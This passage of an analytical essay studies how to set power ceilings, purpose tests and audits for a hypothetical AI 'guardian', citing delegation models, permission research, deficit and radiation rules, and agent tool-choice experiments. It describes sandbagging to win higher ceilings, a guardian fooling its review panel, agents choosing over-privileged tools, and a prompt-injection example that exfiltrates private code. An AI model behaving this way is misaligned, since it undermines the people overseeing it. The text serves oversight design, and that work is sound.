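Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the guardian needs at most *q* orders in a month. Let *c*ₛ be the harm from each needed order that the ceiling blocks (the shortage cost), and *c*ₑ the harm from each order that the ceiling allows but the guardian doesn't need (the excess cost). Raising the ceiling by one order helps only if the need is greater than *q*, so it is worthwhile as long as

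*c*ₛ(1 − *F*(*q*)) > *c*ₑ*F*(*q*).

The best ceiling is therefore the point where

*F*(*q*) = *c*ₛ / (*c*ₛ + *c*ₑ).

In words, the ceiling should cover a share of months equal to the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs.

Suppose the guardian needs eight orders in an average month. It needs at most 10 in 80% of months, at most 20 in 95% and at most 40 in 99%. The best ceiling then depends on how much worse it is to block a needed order than to allow a spare one:

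| Shortage cost for each unit of excess cost | Share of months to cover | Ceiling | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| 19 | 95% | 20 | 12 |
| 99 | 99% | 40 | 32 |

A spare order does no harm unless the guardian misuses it, so the excess cost is the chance of misuse multiplied by the harm that would follow. A good purpose test lowers that chance. If the shortage cost is 19 and the test prevents four in five misuses, the excess cost falls from 1 to 0.2. The share to cover rises to 19/19.2, or about 99%, and the ceiling doubles from 20 to about 40. Founders who overestimate the test would therefore set the ceiling far too high.

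### Why rare catastrophes make the rule hard to use

The rule requires a good estimate of how often extreme needs occur, but there are few records of them. Even if the founders had five years of monthly figures, there would be a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that none of the 60 months came from the worst 1%. The founders could then learn almost nothing from the records about whether the ceiling should be 40 or 400. No guardian has ever operated, so they would have to guess its needs from the history of wars and other crises.

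One cautious approach is to choose the quantity that does best under the worst pattern of demand consistent with a few known facts. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) applies this method to goods for which extreme demand is relatively common. The best quantity can rise or fall as extremes become more likely, so founders can't assume that greater fear of catastrophe always justifies a higher ceiling.

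The harms are uncertain too. The simple rule assumes that each blocked order does the same harm, but the tenth blocked order in a war might do much more harm than the first. Ghosh, Sahare and Mukhoti (2020), in *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand*, extend the rule to critical goods, for which the harm grows faster than the shortage or excess. They also have to estimate demand from samples, which is hardest when the important cases are rare.

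### A guardian that does too much

The inventory rule doesn't describe how the guardian chooses to use its power. In the late 1970s, the economist Bengt Holmström began the formal study of a related problem, in which someone delegates decisions to a better-informed agent who wants something slightly different. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies a standard model of this problem to AI.

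The need for action, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, 0 might mean that the guardian should disable no tanks and 1 that it should disable 1,000. Only the guardian knows *θ*. The founders want the action *a* to equal *θ*, and their loss is the squared error, (*a* − *θ*)². The guardian prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If *b* is 0.25, it wants to disable 250 more tanks than the founders want in every crisis.

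With a ceiling of *k*, the guardian does what it wants until it reaches the ceiling, so its action is the smaller of *θ* + *b* and *k*. If *k* is between *b* and 1, the founders' expected loss is

*L*(*k*) = *kb*² + (1 − *k*)³/3 − 2*b*³/3.

The loss is lowest when (1 − *k*)² = *b*², so the best ceiling is 1 − *b*. The ceiling restricts the guardian whenever the need is above *k* − *b*. The action is then always *k*, so *k* should equal the average need in those cases. For a bias of 0.25, the best ceiling is 0.75, which restricts the guardian when the need is between 0.5 and 1.

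The expected loss is then 0.0417. Without a ceiling it would be 0.0625, because the guardian would always overshoot by 0.25. A ceiling of 0.5 also gives a loss of 0.0625, so a ceiling that is too tight can cancel the whole benefit.

Even with the best ceiling, the guardian acts exactly at its limit in half of all crises. It does too much when the need is 0.6 and too little when the need is 0.9.

### How a purpose test changes the best ceiling

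Bergemann and colleagues' model contains no purpose test, but it can represent one as something that reduces the bias. The following figures are an application of their formula. Suppose that a panel rejects the guardian's most excessive proposals, and this reduces *b* from 0.25 to 0.1:

| Ceiling | Loss if the purpose test works (*b* = 0.1) | Loss if it fails (*b* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0460 | 0.0625 |
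| 0.75 | 0.0120 | 0.0417 |
| 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0462 |
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0625 |

With a working test, the best ceiling rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.0087. Keeping the ceiling at 0.75 would be worse than having none, because it would mostly block actions the founders wanted.

If the founders raise the ceiling to 0.9 and the test then fails, the loss is 0.0462. That is more than five times what they expected, and worse than the 0.0417 they would have lost by leaving the ceiling at 0.75. The two layers are therefore partly substitutes, and relying on one leads to a larger loss if it fails.

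The founders can allow for this in advance. When the bias is uncertain, Bergemann and colleagues show that the best single ceiling is

*k* = 1 − √E[*b*²],

where E[*b*²] is the average squared bias, as long as no possible bias is greater than the resulting ceiling. If the purpose test works 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0205, and the best ceiling is about 0.86. Squaring gives large biases extra weight, so even an occasional failure lowers the ceiling noticeably.

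A ceiling of 0.9 would give a lower expected loss than one of 0.75 as long as the test failed less than about 43% of the time. This assumes that a failed test only returns the bias to 0.25. A guardian that had learned to fool the panel might act right up to its ceiling every time. The loss would then be about 0.146 with a ceiling of 0.75 and 0.243 with a ceiling of 0.9, and the best ceiling would be 0.5.

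Squared error also treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad. Founders who think wrongly disarming a country is worse than leaving an army with some of its tanks should set the ceiling lower than the formula suggests.

### When stronger systems have more bias

AI companies often test what a model can do before deciding how much freedom to give it. The founders might do the same with a guardian, but a strong system could deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide its abilities but can't fake abilities it lacks.

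Suppose the founders are equally likely to get a weaker guardian with a bias of 0.1 or a stronger one with a bias of 0.3. If they knew which they had, they would set a ceiling of 0.9 for the weaker guardian and 0.7 for the stronger. But the stronger guardian could then get more power by pretending to be weak. To prevent this, the founders must never give a higher ceiling for a lower score, and their best option is to ignore the scores and use one ceiling for both. If both guardians can act beyond it, that ceiling is 1 − √0.05, or about 0.78.

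If the stronger guardian has the smaller bias, the founders can give it the ceiling of 0.9, and the weaker guardian can't pass the tests needed to imitate it. The tests therefore let the founders do as well as if they had known each system's bias from the start.

Bias could also rise and then fall as systems become more capable. The best policy would then group some systems under a common ceiling and relax it only for those that had proved they were extremely capable. But this policy assumes that the founders know how bias varies with capability. If they don't, rewarding high scores with higher ceilings is dangerous, because the most capable guardian can do the most with the extra power.

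### When the founders can't estimate the need

The ceiling of 1 − *b* also assumes that every level of need is equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the founders know the possible range of needs but have no idea how likely each one is. It looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst case.

They find that if *b* is at most 0.5, no fixed set of permitted actions does better by this standard than full discretion. With a bias of 0.25, the worst-case loss under full discretion is 0.0625. A ceiling of 0.75 has the same worst-case loss, because the guardian can overshoot by 0.25 when the need is small and falls short by 0.25 when the need is 1. Founders who choose this ceiling therefore do better than under full discretion if needs turn out to be spread evenly, and no worse in the worst case. But a ceiling of 0.5 would raise the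 worst-case loss to 0.25.

Adding some randomness to the rule can reduce the worst-case loss. In an example with a bias of 0.5, He and colleagues require an action of 0.25 with probability one third and otherwise let the agent choose any action from 0.5 to 1. This lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best possible rule always allows a low default action, prohibits the actions just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range. At the same bias, the default is about 0.41 and the higher range starts no lower than 0.59.

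The prohibited gap discourages the agent from asking for a little more than the default whenever it can. An agent that wants more must take a much larger action, which is attractive only when the need is fairly high. The gap is useful for designing emergency powers, but the lottery is less practical, because few governments would accept a guardian that failed to stop an invasion because of a random draw.

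These models also assume that the guardian wants roughly what the founders want. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that might be either perfectly helpful or completely hostile. In its example, a quarter of patients need treatment, and doctors use the AI's advice to decide whom to treat. If the doctors give the AI only information that separates 1% of patients from the rest, a hostile AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. Letting the AI influence more patients increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

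In the simplest version, giving the AI more influence improves the best outcome and worsens the worst one in a constant ratio. Founders who weighed the two outcomes in fixed proportions would then give the AI either full influence or none. A moderate ceiling therefore makes more sense for a guardian with a small bias than for one that might be an enemy. If the guardian might be an enemy, the founders should start from the greatest harm they could survive and set the ceiling to keep possible harm below that.

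### Permissions that change with the task

The ceiling described so far is the same for every task. Under it, a guardian that usually inspects data centres and occasionally stops an invasion would have far more power than it needs on most days. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much unnecessary power an office agent loses when its permissions depend on the task.

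Noyan used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an imaginary company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it required. Three layers determined which permissions the agent could have. A fixed ceiling listed the permissions available to each department, a small AI model predicted which ones a task needed, and a set of rules prohibited dangerous combinations. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100, weighting each permission from 1 to 3 according to its risk.

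An agent with all 15 permissions had a total permission weight of 31. The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of this weight on average, and the ceiling and model together removed 84.4%. The ceiling left a very wide margin above what any single task needed because it had to cover everything a department might do.

The model worked well partly because it was strict, and it often withheld permissions that a task needed. Noyan tried several settings, which show the trade-off directly:

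| Setting | Tasks that received every permission they needed | Average weight of unnecessary permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 73% | 0.42 |
| Recommended | 79% | 0.53 |
| Loosest | 84% | 0.97 |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should provide every needed permission in more than 90% of tasks and keep its grants at least 90% precise. No setting met both conditions. A guardian with the recommended setting might lack a necessary power in about one operation in five.

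When the model was working, the department ceiling overrode it in only two of the 100 tasks, and both times it removed permissions the task needed. But if an attacker bypassed the model, the ceiling would be the main remaining limit, and the average weight of the agent's permissions would rise from about 4.9 to 22.4. A ceiling may therefore look useless while the purpose test works, so founders should judge it by how much power it leaves the agent when that test fails.

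The rules prohibiting certain combinations of permissions also had no effect while the model was working. Without the model, they reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one of two conflicting permissions, but the rules had removed it because the department's ceiling included both. Noyan suggests blocking a permission only when an agent tries to use it after using the conflicting one, but didn't test this.

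All the tasks were honest requests, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle an attacker who described a task misleadingly. A guardian's tasks would also be much less predictable than those of an office with a written list of duties.

### Power that becomes more expensive

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose letting an agent's permissions expand during a task while making each expansion harder. It works like this:

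1. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, which cost nothing.
2. It can request more within an outer boundary set by its owner. A program refuses anything beyond the boundary and any forbidden combination.
3. Each extra permission costs points for every minute that the agent holds it. The price rises with the power of the permission, the number of recent requests and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination.
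4. The agent pays from a budget that refills slowly. It can see the prices and give back permissions early to save points.
5. Extra permissions expire after a fixed time, and the program withdraws them all if the budget runs out.
6. If the agent can't afford a request that is otherwise allowed, the owner decides whether to give it more points for that purpose.

The price per minute is

*s* × Σ *hw*,

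where *w* is a permission's power, *h* is the surcharge for repeated requests, *s* is the surcharge for approaching a forbidden combination, and the sum covers all the extra permissions that the agent holds. In one possible scale, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Suppose the rules forbid combining untrusted information, private data and a way to send data out. With one of the three, *s* is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the program refuses the last one at any price.

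In a simulated example, a coding agent has to repair a public project. It reads the code for six minutes, gets permission to write for six minutes, then gives back its read and write permissions. This comes to 93 points, whereas requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have come to 240.

In another example, a malicious message tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private projects, but each request uses more of its budget than the last, and it doesn't have enough left for a ninth. The budget runs out after about 18 minutes, and the agent loses access to all eight. This limits how much the agent can read and for how long, but the ban on the combination is what prevents it from publishing the code.

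Parkinson and colleagues show that the budget limits extra power however the agent behaves. Over any period, the total power of its extra permissions multiplied by the time it holds them can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any points the owner adds. If the budget starts at 600 and refills at 5 points a minute, the limit for an hour is 900 if the owner adds no points. The guarantee holds only if every action goes through the program that issues permissions, and the agent may briefly exceed the limit while the program withdraws them.

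The proposal fits the narrowing rule, since no number of points can get an agent a permission outside the outer boundary. But it has two weaknesses when the agent is a guardian. First, limiting how long an agent holds a power doesn't limit what it does in that time, and a guardian could destroy an army in minutes. Parkinson and colleagues recommend prohibiting irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. Second, several real emergencies at once look much like an attack on the agent. A guardian facing three invasions would make many urgent requests, and the surcharge would be highest when the guardian most needed to act.

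The examples come from a short simulation with invented figures. It is not yet known whether AI agents would respond to the prices by choosing less powerful tools. This matters because today's agents often use more power than a task needs.

### Reserves, temporary grants and tiers

Founders can also keep the ordinary ceiling low and set aside extra power for emergencies. There are three main ways to do this:

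| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency reserve | 10 orders a month, plus 60 extra orders a year | Limits the total extra power | An enemy can try to use it up |
| Temporary grant | A cap of 40 orders for the next 14 days | Ends without another decision | A fast action can do lasting harm before it ends |
| Tiers | Up to 10 orders freely, and up to 40 after an outside check | Concentrates scrutiny on the largest uses of power | The check may take too long |

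As with any exception, the real ceiling is the highest number of orders the guardian could reach, even if the founders expect it to stay at 10 in most months.

A reserve works well when bad months are rare. A standing cap of 40 orders a month would allow 480 a year. With the reserve in the table, the guardian could still issue 40 orders in each of two bad months, but no more than 180 in the whole year. However, a hostile country could provoke several small crises to use up the reserve before starting a real war. Founders could keep part of the reserve for invasions that outside observers had confirmed.

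The founders would also have to decide whether several powers should share one reserve. With a shared reserve, the guardian could make fewer inspections and issue more withdrawal orders in a year with many border disputes. But *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) finds that linking decisions brings no worst-case benefit when the founders don't know how needs are distributed or related. This result assumes that losses from different decisions add up and that preferences follow a similar pattern for each. It wouldn't apply if, for example, inspections and disabling orders together could cripple a country that would have survived either one. A shared limit might then be worthwhile as protection against the combined harm.

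Temporary grants shorten the time spare power is available for misuse. They suit reversible powers, such as extra surveillance during a crisis. Founders should require a new decision for each renewal, because automatic renewals would turn a grant into a permanent increase.

Tiers resemble arrangements that governments already use. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes world trade rules that let a government choose any tariff below an agreed cap but require its circumstances to be verified before it exceeds the cap. German law similarly limits government borrowing but has an exception for emergencies. According to *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016), the exception once covered any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 it has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's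 control, and parliament must approve both its use and a plan to repay the extra debt.

Halac and Yared prove that this kind of rule is best when the burden of checking is low enough. The agent acts freely up to a threshold, and above it can ask for an audit that reveals the true need. Auditing everything is never best, however small the burden, so the founders shouldn't send routine orders through the emergency procedure. When the burden is higher, it can be better to check only medium-sized requests and leave the largest unchecked. Leaving the largest unchecked would be reckless for a guardian, because an unnecessary large order could do the most harm.

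The proof also assumes that the audit is always correct. A panel may misjudge a guardian, so the upper tier needs its own fixed limit. The audit must also be fast enough for the crisis. If confirming an invasion takes two days and the defending army can hold out for only one, the extra orders in the upper tier won't help. The founders would have to speed up the audit or give the lower tier enough power for the first day.

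## Keeping ceilings from becoming targets

Suppose the founders expect a guardian to need about eight orders a month and set the cap at 20. In its first year it issues eight or nine a month. By its fifth year it issues 19 every month and the panel approves them all, although the world is no more dangerous than before. The guardian has stayed within the cap, but the purpose test no longer restricts it.

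A ceiling could become a target without anyone intending it, because a number is easier to defend than a judgment. A panel member who refuses an order has to argue that something milder would have worked, and will get the blame if a war follows. A member who approves it can tell critics that the founders allowed 20 orders and this was only the fourteenth. Over time, people may treat "within the limit" as "justified". A guardian that learns from the panel's decisions would then learn that the panel approves large orders as easily as small ones. The biased guardian in the delegation models, by contrast, pushes against its ceiling from the first day.

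The evidence on this failure comes from governments and employers that work under numerical limits, and from tests of today's AI agents.

### The European deficit limit

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set a ceiling of 3% of GDP on the annual deficits of European Union governments. In *Bunching at 3 Percent*, Caselli and Wingender (2018) used figures for EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017 to study how this ceiling affected the whole range of budgets, from large deficits to large surpluses.

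Countries that adopted the ceiling differed from the others in wealth, debt and much else, so a simple comparison would mislead. Caselli and Wingender dealt with this in four steps:

1. They estimated the probability *p* that a country would adopt the ceiling in a given year, using its past deficits, debt, income, inflation and other characteristics.
2. They gave each country-year without the ceiling a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), so that countries resembling the adopters counted for more.
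3. They drew one smooth curve showing how common each budget balance was under the ceiling, and another for the weighted comparison group.
4. They measured how much higher the curve for the adopters was in the range around the ceiling.

If *f*₁ is the curve with the ceiling, *f*₀ the curve without it and *y* the budget balance, the extra share of budgets in that range is

*B* = ∫ [*f*₁(*y*) − *f*₀(*y*)] d*y*,

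taken between the two points where the curves cross. The curves crossed at a deficit of 4.3% and a surplus of 3.3%, and *B* was about 0.19. In other words, the ceiling moved nearly 20% of the budgets into that range. About 86% of them would otherwise have been larger deficits, and the rest larger surpluses. On average, the ceiling improved budget balances by 1.5% of GDP.

Caselli and Wingender's result doesn't show that governments crowded just below the 3% ceiling, though their term for it, "magnet", suggests this. The range is nearly eight percentage points wide and includes balanced budgets as well as deficits that broke the rule.

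The fall in large surpluses is the closest match to a ceiling becoming a target, because it would mean that careful governments relaxed. But it amounted to only 2.5% of the budgets, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. Another estimate suggests that the ceiling reduced deficits by about 1% of GDP even among governments whose deficits were just inside it. That estimate assumes that the ceiling didn't change how countries ranked from largest deficit to largest surplus.

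The main result is uncertain too. Its standard error is 8 percentage points, and the estimate falls from 19% to about 15% when the sample leaves out the 1970s and 1980s. Many countries also accepted the ceiling on the day they joined the EU, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of membership. Caselli and Wingender didn't test why governments responded as they did.

The study is therefore good evidence that a numerical limit can restrain the heaviest users, even when they keep exceeding it, but weak evidence that it encourages moderate users to do more.

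### Radiation limits and the duty below them

Radiation protection combines a ceiling with something close to a purpose test. American rules limit a nuclear worker's dose to 5 rem a year, and they also require employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). An employer could therefore break the rules by exposing a worker to 4 rem if cheap shielding would have halved the dose.

McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that average doses have been well below 5 rem under this combination. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which advises governments on dose limits, recommends a limit of 2 rem a year on average. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once decided not to adopt that limit, partly because workers already received less. After 50 years of ALARA, doses don't seem to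 have risen to the 5 rem limit.

In 1991 the international commission added a figure called a dose constraint between the limit and the duty. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dose constraints* (2011) describes it as a value below which employers should plan to keep every dose from a particular source, such as a power plant or a type of maintenance work. It is normally a fraction of the legal limit. It is meant partly to keep workers within the limit and partly to ensure fairness, because a plan with a low total dose can still give one worker an unfairly high dose.

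Suppose ten workers have to repair a pump. Under one plan, each receives 0.4 rem, for a total of 4. Under another, an expert does most of the work and receives 3 rem while the other nine receive 0.1 rem each, for a total of 3.9. Both plans keep every worker under the limit of 5 rem, and an employer who looked only at the total would choose the second, which harms the expert. A constraint of 1 rem per worker rules out that plan.

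A constraint can become a target as well. The international commission therefore advised against choosing in advance a dose at which employers may stop trying to reduce exposure further. Some nuclear operators feared that constraints would add a burden to already strict rules, and the Nuclear Energy Agency discussed the risk that people would treat the constraint as a second limit. The commission also warned against artificially dividing one source into several to avoid protecting people.

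A guardian's founders could use a similar planning figure for each operation. Before acting in a border crisis, the guardian might estimate that it will need to disable at most 60 tanks. The ceiling might be much higher, but going over 60 would trigger an investigation. The panel would have to count all orders in a crisis together. Otherwise, the guardian could divide the operation into three and plan for 60 tanks in each. The panel would also have to ask whether disabling 20 tanks would have been enough.

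### The American plan to drop ALARA

American regulators are now trying to remove the duty and keep the limit. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to reconsider ALARA, and in July 2026 the agency proposed deleting it from its rules. The Energy Department had already stopped using it. The proposal was still pending when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on it in late August. ASNT, a professional society for people who test materials, says a final rule could take effect in early 2027.

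The argument for the change is an example of people preferring a number to a judgment. The industry's main complaint was that "reasonable" is subjective, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The NRC considered clarifying the word but concluded that this probably wouldn't end the disputes. It proposed a "less-subjective, graded approach" instead.

Under that approach, employers must do more as expected doses rise. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists training for workers above 0.1 rem a year, individual monitoring above 0.5 rem, and a limit of 5 rem. Below the limit, an employer could also argue that further protection costs too much. The proposal gives $5,200 as an example of a reasonable cost for avoiding one person-rem (one rem received by one person). Suppose shielding costs $20,000 and reduces ten workers' doses by 0.3 rem each. That avoids 3 person-rem, worth $15,600,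 so the employer could leave the shielding out. If it reduced their doses by 0.5 rem each, the benefit would be worth $26,000, and the employer could not reject the shielding as too expensive.

Supporters of the change don't expect doses to rise much. Work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, so employers already have reason to avoid it. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) adds that existing licence holders could keep their current programmes. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that companies wouldn't "let everything run up to the limits".

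Others would rather improve the duty than drop it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that ALARA allows trade-offs, and that critics wrongly take it to require the lowest possible dose. Kathryn Higley, who leads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, warns that a worker who wears a respirator to avoid a small dose may suffer heat stress that does more harm. But she also says that without ALARA, the United States may need to change its 5 rem limit to match the international one.

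Higley's point about the limit is consistent with the delegation models, in which the best ceiling is lower without a working purpose test. Founders who drop the test because nobody can agree on its meaning should lower the ceiling at the same time.

### Why the two cases might differ

Comparing radiation with budgets can't prove that ALARA kept doses low or that European governments needed a similar duty, because the two differ in several other ways.

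Less radiation is almost always better for a worker, if protection has no side effects, but a government may have good reasons to run a larger deficit in a recession. Some of a guardian's powers are like radiation and others are like deficits. Founders can simply tell it to destroy as few tanks as possible, but telling it to send as few warnings as possible could cause a war.

The incentives also differ. High doses cost an employer time and money, while interest groups press a government with a surplus to spend it. Using more power may have no downside for a guardian unless the founders add one, such as the points system described earlier.

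If the United States drops ALARA, researchers will get better evidence of whether the duty itself keeps doses low. If doses rise towards the 5 rem limit, the duty was responsible for much of the restraint. If they stay low for years, the employers' own incentives were probably enough, though a few years of low doses wouldn't settle the question, because many employers might keep their old habits for a while.

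### How AI agents choose among permitted tools

Three experiments from 2026 test whether AI agents use more power than a task needs when their permissions allow it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 544 simulated tasks called ToolPrivBench. Each task comes with six tools, three with limited powers and three with broader ones, and any of the six can do the job alone. For example, an agent might be able to change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database.

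Let *p*(*t*) be the power of tool *t*. An agent makes an over-privileged choice if it uses a tool *h* while there is still an untried tool *l* that could do the job and has less power:

*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*).

Yang and colleagues tested 11 models, and six of them made such a choice in more than 30% of tasks. Rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Temporary errors made the problem worse. The less powerful tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one less powerful tool and in another 35 after trying two. A guardian might similarly move from warnings to force because a government's office was closed when the first two warnings arrived.

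Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices, such as using an administrator's password to read a calendar. One method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at these choices worked better and reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%.

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on office tasks involving email, online shopping and files. In some tasks, the model had to choose a "skill", a written guide to a type of job. In others, the researchers assigned the guide, and the model had to choose tools while following it. The models failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices, mostly by going beyond what the task needed.

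Failure rates rose to between 75% and 98% when a broader tool was more convenient because it required the agent to fill in fewer details. They were almost as high when a request was close to the limit of what the guide permitted. The guides stated their limits in plain language, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models treated them as advice.

The figures for tool choice need some care because the scoring counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, so an agent could fail by adding a harmless extra tool. The figures for skill choice are better evidence, because an agent failed only by picking a guide with a higher privilege level than necessary or by giving no usable answer. The models also received no instruction to prefer the least powerful skill.

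In an October 2026 experiment, described in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested a simple remedy on eight models, using all 544 ToolPrivBench tasks. In some runs, they labeled each tool with its type of power and a "cost" from 1 to 10. In others, they told the agent to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry after a failure, or combined these instructions with the labels. In control runs, the labels gave only each tool's response time.

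The privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the response times never reduced them. But the labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one limited tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried each of the three limited tools once and then switched. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which then worked.

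Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, finishing 18.8% of all tasks without any powerful tool when it had no help, 21.5% with labels and 51.1% with both kinds of help. Five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of tasks this way even in their best setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it often stopped after the errors and reported that it had failed. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend labels as an addition to outside enforcement. A guardian's options could carry labels too, as long as the guardian couldn't edit them.

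All three experiments used simulated tasks and models older than today's best. The experiments show that agents often choose more power than they need, but not that a ceiling becomes a target. Each task started afresh, with no panel, no record of earlier approvals and no chance for habits to build up over months. The closest result to a change over time was the failure after errors, which happened within five turns. To test for drift, researchers would have to run the same agent and reviewers together through hundreds of decisions and see whether both relaxed.

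### Clustering just below the ceiling

Founders can look for signs of drift in the guardian's record. The most obvious sign is a large number of actions just inside a limit. Economists usually test for this by fitting a smooth curve to the data away from the limit, extending the curve to the limit, and counting how many more cases fall just inside the limit than the curve predicts.

Suppose the guardian may ban military flights over a border for up to 72 hours at a time, and has issued 340 bans:

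| Length of ban | Number of bans |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 hours | 160 |
| 12 to 24 hours | 80 |
| 24 to 36 hours | 40 |
| 36 to 48 hours | 20 |
| 48 to 60 hours | 10 |
| 60 to 72 hours | 30 |

Each group except the last is half the size of the one before it. If the pattern had continued, there would have been five bans of 60 to 72 hours, and another five crises would have called for a ban of more than 72 hours (2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 and so on). The ceiling would have cut those five bans to 72 hours, putting them in the last group too, so the founders should expect ten bans there. They have 30, which leaves 20 unexplained. If crises arise independently, the probability of getting 30 or more by chance is less than one in a million.

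The allowance for shortened bans matters because a ceiling produces some clustering even when everyone behaves well. Clustering is a reason to investigate, and the amount measured depends on the curve used for comparison. Caselli and Wingender note that analysts using the standard method must decide which data around the limit to leave out, and that the method works best with many observations. A monthly count of orders gives only 12 figures a year, so founders will learn more from quantities they can measure for every action, such as the length of a ban.

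Outside experts could read the facts of each crisis and estimate how long the ban needed to be, without seeing the ceiling or the guardian's proposal. If they repeatedly say 24 hours when the guardian asked for 70, the panel should shorten the bans. The founders could also leave the ceiling out of the panel's papers, so that members would be less likely to treat it as a standard for what is reasonable. The ceiling would still hold, because a program enforces it.

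The founders could also test the guardian by simulating the same crisis three times, with ceilings of 48, 72 and 96 hours. If a day is clearly enough but the guardian proposes 46, 70 and 94 hours, it is treating the ceiling as a target. A guardian that recognised the simulation might behave better than usual, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one.

### Refusals that stop

A panel that never refuses anything may have an excellent guardian or may have stopped looking. Suppose it refused 12 of the guardian's first 100 proposals and none of the next 50. If the chance of a refusal were still 12%, the probability of 50 approvals in a row would be

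0.88⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0017,

or about 1 in 600. Something has almost certainly changed, but the calculation can't tell the founders whether it was the guardian, the panel or the kind of crisis.

They can find out by adding a few improper proposals that the panel doesn't know are tests. If the panel still refuses most of them, the guardian has probably improved. If the panel approves them, it is no longer applying the purpose test, perhaps because reviewers stop paying attention after a long run of good proposals. The founders could then replace some members and ask one member to argue against each large order. The test proposals must never reach the systems that carry out orders.

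Founders should also count the orders that the panel reduced. A panel that approves everything but often shortens bans, for example from 70 hours to 20, is still doing its job. Setting a quota for refusals would be a mistake, because the panel could treat it as a target and meet it by refusing a few harmless orders.

### Copied justifications

When people stop thinking about a decision, they often reuse the reasons from the last one. A program can look for repeated wording by comparing short runs of words. If *U* and *V* are the sets of five-word runs in two justifications, their similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either:

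|*U* ∩ *V*| / |*U* ∪ *V*|.

If two texts each have 100 different runs and share 80 of them, their similarity is 80/120, or 67%. That would be suspicious if the texts were about crises on different continents. But a language model can easily reword the same empty reason many times, so this check catches only careless copying.

A better test is whether the reasons fit the case. The founders could remove the names and places from five justifications and ask a reader to match them to the five crises. Someone guessing at random would get one right on average, or about 20 out of 100 over 20 such sets. If careful readers get only 25 right, the justifications contain almost nothing specific to the crises they are supposed to explain.

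The remedy is to require specific reasons. Besides listing the options it rejected, the guardian could be required to give evidence that the mildest of them would fail and to explain why it chose that exact amount of force or length of time. Being within the limit shouldn't count as a reason.

If clustering continues despite these measures, the founders can still lower the ceiling. A 48-hour limit would have shortened 40 of the 340 flight bans. About 20 of those were the unexplained ones, so it would have cut short roughly one needed ban for every suspicious one.

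## Keeping appeals to purpose from raising the ceilings

The narrowing rule binds the panel but not the founders, who can still amend the mandate. Founders can lower a ceiling, but they will usually face more pressure to raise one. If they raise a ceiling after every crisis, the guardian will eventually have few limits left. This ratchet can happen even when each increase looks reasonable at the time.

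### How the ratchet works

Suppose the cap is 20 orders a month, and three wars threaten to start in the same month. The ratchet then goes through four steps:

1. The cap blocks an order that would probably have stopped one of the wars, and everyone can see the harm.
2. The founders make an exception and raise the cap to 30.
3. The crisis ends, but the cap stays at 30. Governments start to rely on the guardian for disputes they used to settle themselves, and the next request for an increase starts from 30.
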